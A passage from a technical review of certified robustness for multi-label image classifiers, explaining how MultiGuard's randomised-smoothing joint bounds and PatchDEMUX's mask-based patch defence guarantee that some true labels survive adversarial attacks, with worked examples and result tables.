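MultiGuard, the defence by Jia and colleagues, uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs an ordinary multi-label classifier on them. The classifier assigns exactly k′ labels to each copy. Let p_i be the probability that the classifier assigns label i to a noisy copy. MultiGuard returns the k labels with the highest p_i.

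The guarantee concerns the overlap between the true labels, L(x), and the returned labels, g_k. For a perturbation δ with an L2 norm of at most R,

|L(x) ∩ g_k(x + δ)| ≥ e

so at least e of the true labels remain among the k returned ones, whatever attack produced δ. Each picture has its own e.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the label probabilities can't change much. A label with probability p keeps at least

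Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability of a wrong label can rise to at most the same expression with a plus sign.

The joint treatment can guarantee a true label when the separate treatment guarantees none. Suppose that R equals σ, a picture has two true labels, and MultiGuard returns two labels. The classifier assigns one label to each copy, choosing each true label in 40% of the copies and each wrong label in at most 2%. When the labels are treated separately, a perturbation might lower each true label's share to 10.5% and raise a wrong label's to 14.6%, so neither true label is guaranteed and e is 0. But the two true labels together account for 80% of the copies, and no allowed perturbation can push that combined share below 43.7%. At least one of them must therefore keep a share of at least 21.9%, which is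 more than any wrong label can reach, so the joint treatment gives an e of 1.

For any u true labels with probabilities that add up to S, the general form is

largest remaining probability ≥ (k′/u) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(S/k′) − R/σ )

A corresponding formula limits how much the probabilities of several wrong labels can rise together. MultiGuard uses either this joint bound or the one computed for labels separately, whichever is tighter.

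Jia and colleagues tested 500 images from each of VOC 2007, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, using ASL classifiers trained on noisy images. The table gives the VOC results for R = 0.5, with σ = 0.5, one label named per copy and three labels returned. Certified precision is e divided by the number of returned labels, and certified recall is e divided by the number of true labels. The first row applies an earlier single-label certificate to each true label separately.

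| Certificate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, each true label separately | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The joint bounds account for the whole improvement, since without them MultiGuard does slightly worse than the earlier method. The precision is low partly because MultiGuard returns three labels per picture and the average picture has only 1.4 true labels, which limits precision to about 47% even without an attack.

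The guarantee covers only very faint perturbations. On a 224 × 224 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.5 corresponds to a root mean square change of about a third of one brightness level out of 255. JMA needed slightly more, 0.41 levels, to change two labels on an undefended Inception classifier. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes MultiGuard less accurate on clean pictures. Returning more labels also lowers precision, although it improves recall. The guarantee is also statistical, because the defender must estimate each p_i from a sample. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 copies per picture and set the confidence at 99.9%.

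MultiGuard treats the labels jointly, but it doesn't use the correlation between them. Its joint bound depends only on the sum of the label probabilities and on the classifier always outputting k′ labels. If k′ is 3, for example, the bound is the same whether two true labels are always predicted for the same noisy copies or never predicted together. Jia and colleagues suggest that future work use more knowledge about the underlying classifier.

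### PatchDEMUX

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) defends against a different attack, the adversarial patch, which can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, so an attacker can print it out and place it in a scene. PatchDEMUX splits a multi-label classifier into one yes-or-no classifier per label and protects each with an existing single-label defence. Jacob and colleagues use PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

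For each label, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and record the answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave the minority answer and add every other mask on top of it. If the answer for one of these masks never changes, return it, since that mask has probably hidden the patch.
3. If no minority mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

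A label is guaranteed if the classifier gets it right under every pair of masks on the clean image. PatchDEMUX counts each present label that is not guaranteed as missed and each absent label that is not guaranteed as a false positive, which gives lower bounds on precision and recall.

This first certificate treats the labels separately, which has the same drawback as in the rainy night example. Jacob and colleagues describe a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people. A patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog or the bicycle, and a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels is guaranteed on its own, so the certified recall is 0. But one patch can't be in both places. The tighter certificate counts how many of these labels a patch could remove at each location and assumes the attacker picks the worst location. That is the bottom left corner, where the patch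 removes at most two labels, so the certified recall is 1/3.

The next table gives average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, on MS-COCO. The patch covers up to 2% of the image, and the defence uses 36 masks.

| Setting | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, no defence | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| Clean pictures, with PatchDEMUX | 85.3% | 81.0% |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8% | 34.9% |
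| Certified, one patch location | 44.9% | 37.5% |

Using the location adds about three points overall and more in the middle of the range. At a certified recall of 50%, it raises the transformer's certified precision from 51.0% to 56.0%. On clean pictures from VOC 2007, which has fewer labels, the transformer scored 96.1% without the defence and 92.6% with it. Its certified average precision on that dataset was 56.0%.

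Even the tighter certificate is more conservative than it needs to be, because it finds the worst patch location for missed labels and the worst for false alarms separately, and these may be different places. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, the certified average precision was 46.0% against an attacker optimising only for missed labels and 49.5% against one optimising only for false alarms. The 44.9% in the table combines the worst of both, which a single patch may not be able to achieve.

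Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between clean and certified results to small objects, which a mask can easily hide along with the patch. Training the classifier on masked pictures raised the certified scores by six to seven points. Larger patches need larger masks, and the certified score falls almost to zero when the patch covers 32% of the picture.

The defence raises the median time per picture from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds. Protecting only one label takes 1.5 seconds, and the other 79 together add only 4.2 seconds because the classifier predicts all the labels for a masked picture at once. Using 16 masks instead of 36 cuts the median time from 5.7 seconds to 1.9 and lowers the scores by at most two points.

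### How many labels survive, and which ones

The two defences' scores aren't comparable, because the defences cover different attacks. If a patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 colour picture and changes every value there by half the full range, its L2 norm is about 27, more than 50 times the R of 0.5 in the MultiGuard table. PatchDEMUX gives no guarantee against a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture.

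For both defences, certifying each label separately wastes information. Joint bounds raised MultiGuard's certified recall on VOC by almost 18 points by using the fixed number of labels per noisy copy. PatchDEMUX's average precision on MS-COCO rose by three points by using the fact that a patch has only one location. Neither gain comes from label correlation in the data or from gradient coupling. A certificate based on coupling would need limits on how the gradients relate to each other at every point within the budget, not only at the original image.

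A joint guarantee is also weaker for any particular label. In the photograph of the rainy night, at least one label survives an attack with a budget of 1.5, but the attacker can choose to remove "car". The joint count is the right measure of what the defence prevents when the attacker wants to hide as many labels as possible, but if the attacker only wants to remove "car", the defender needs a separate guarantee for that label.
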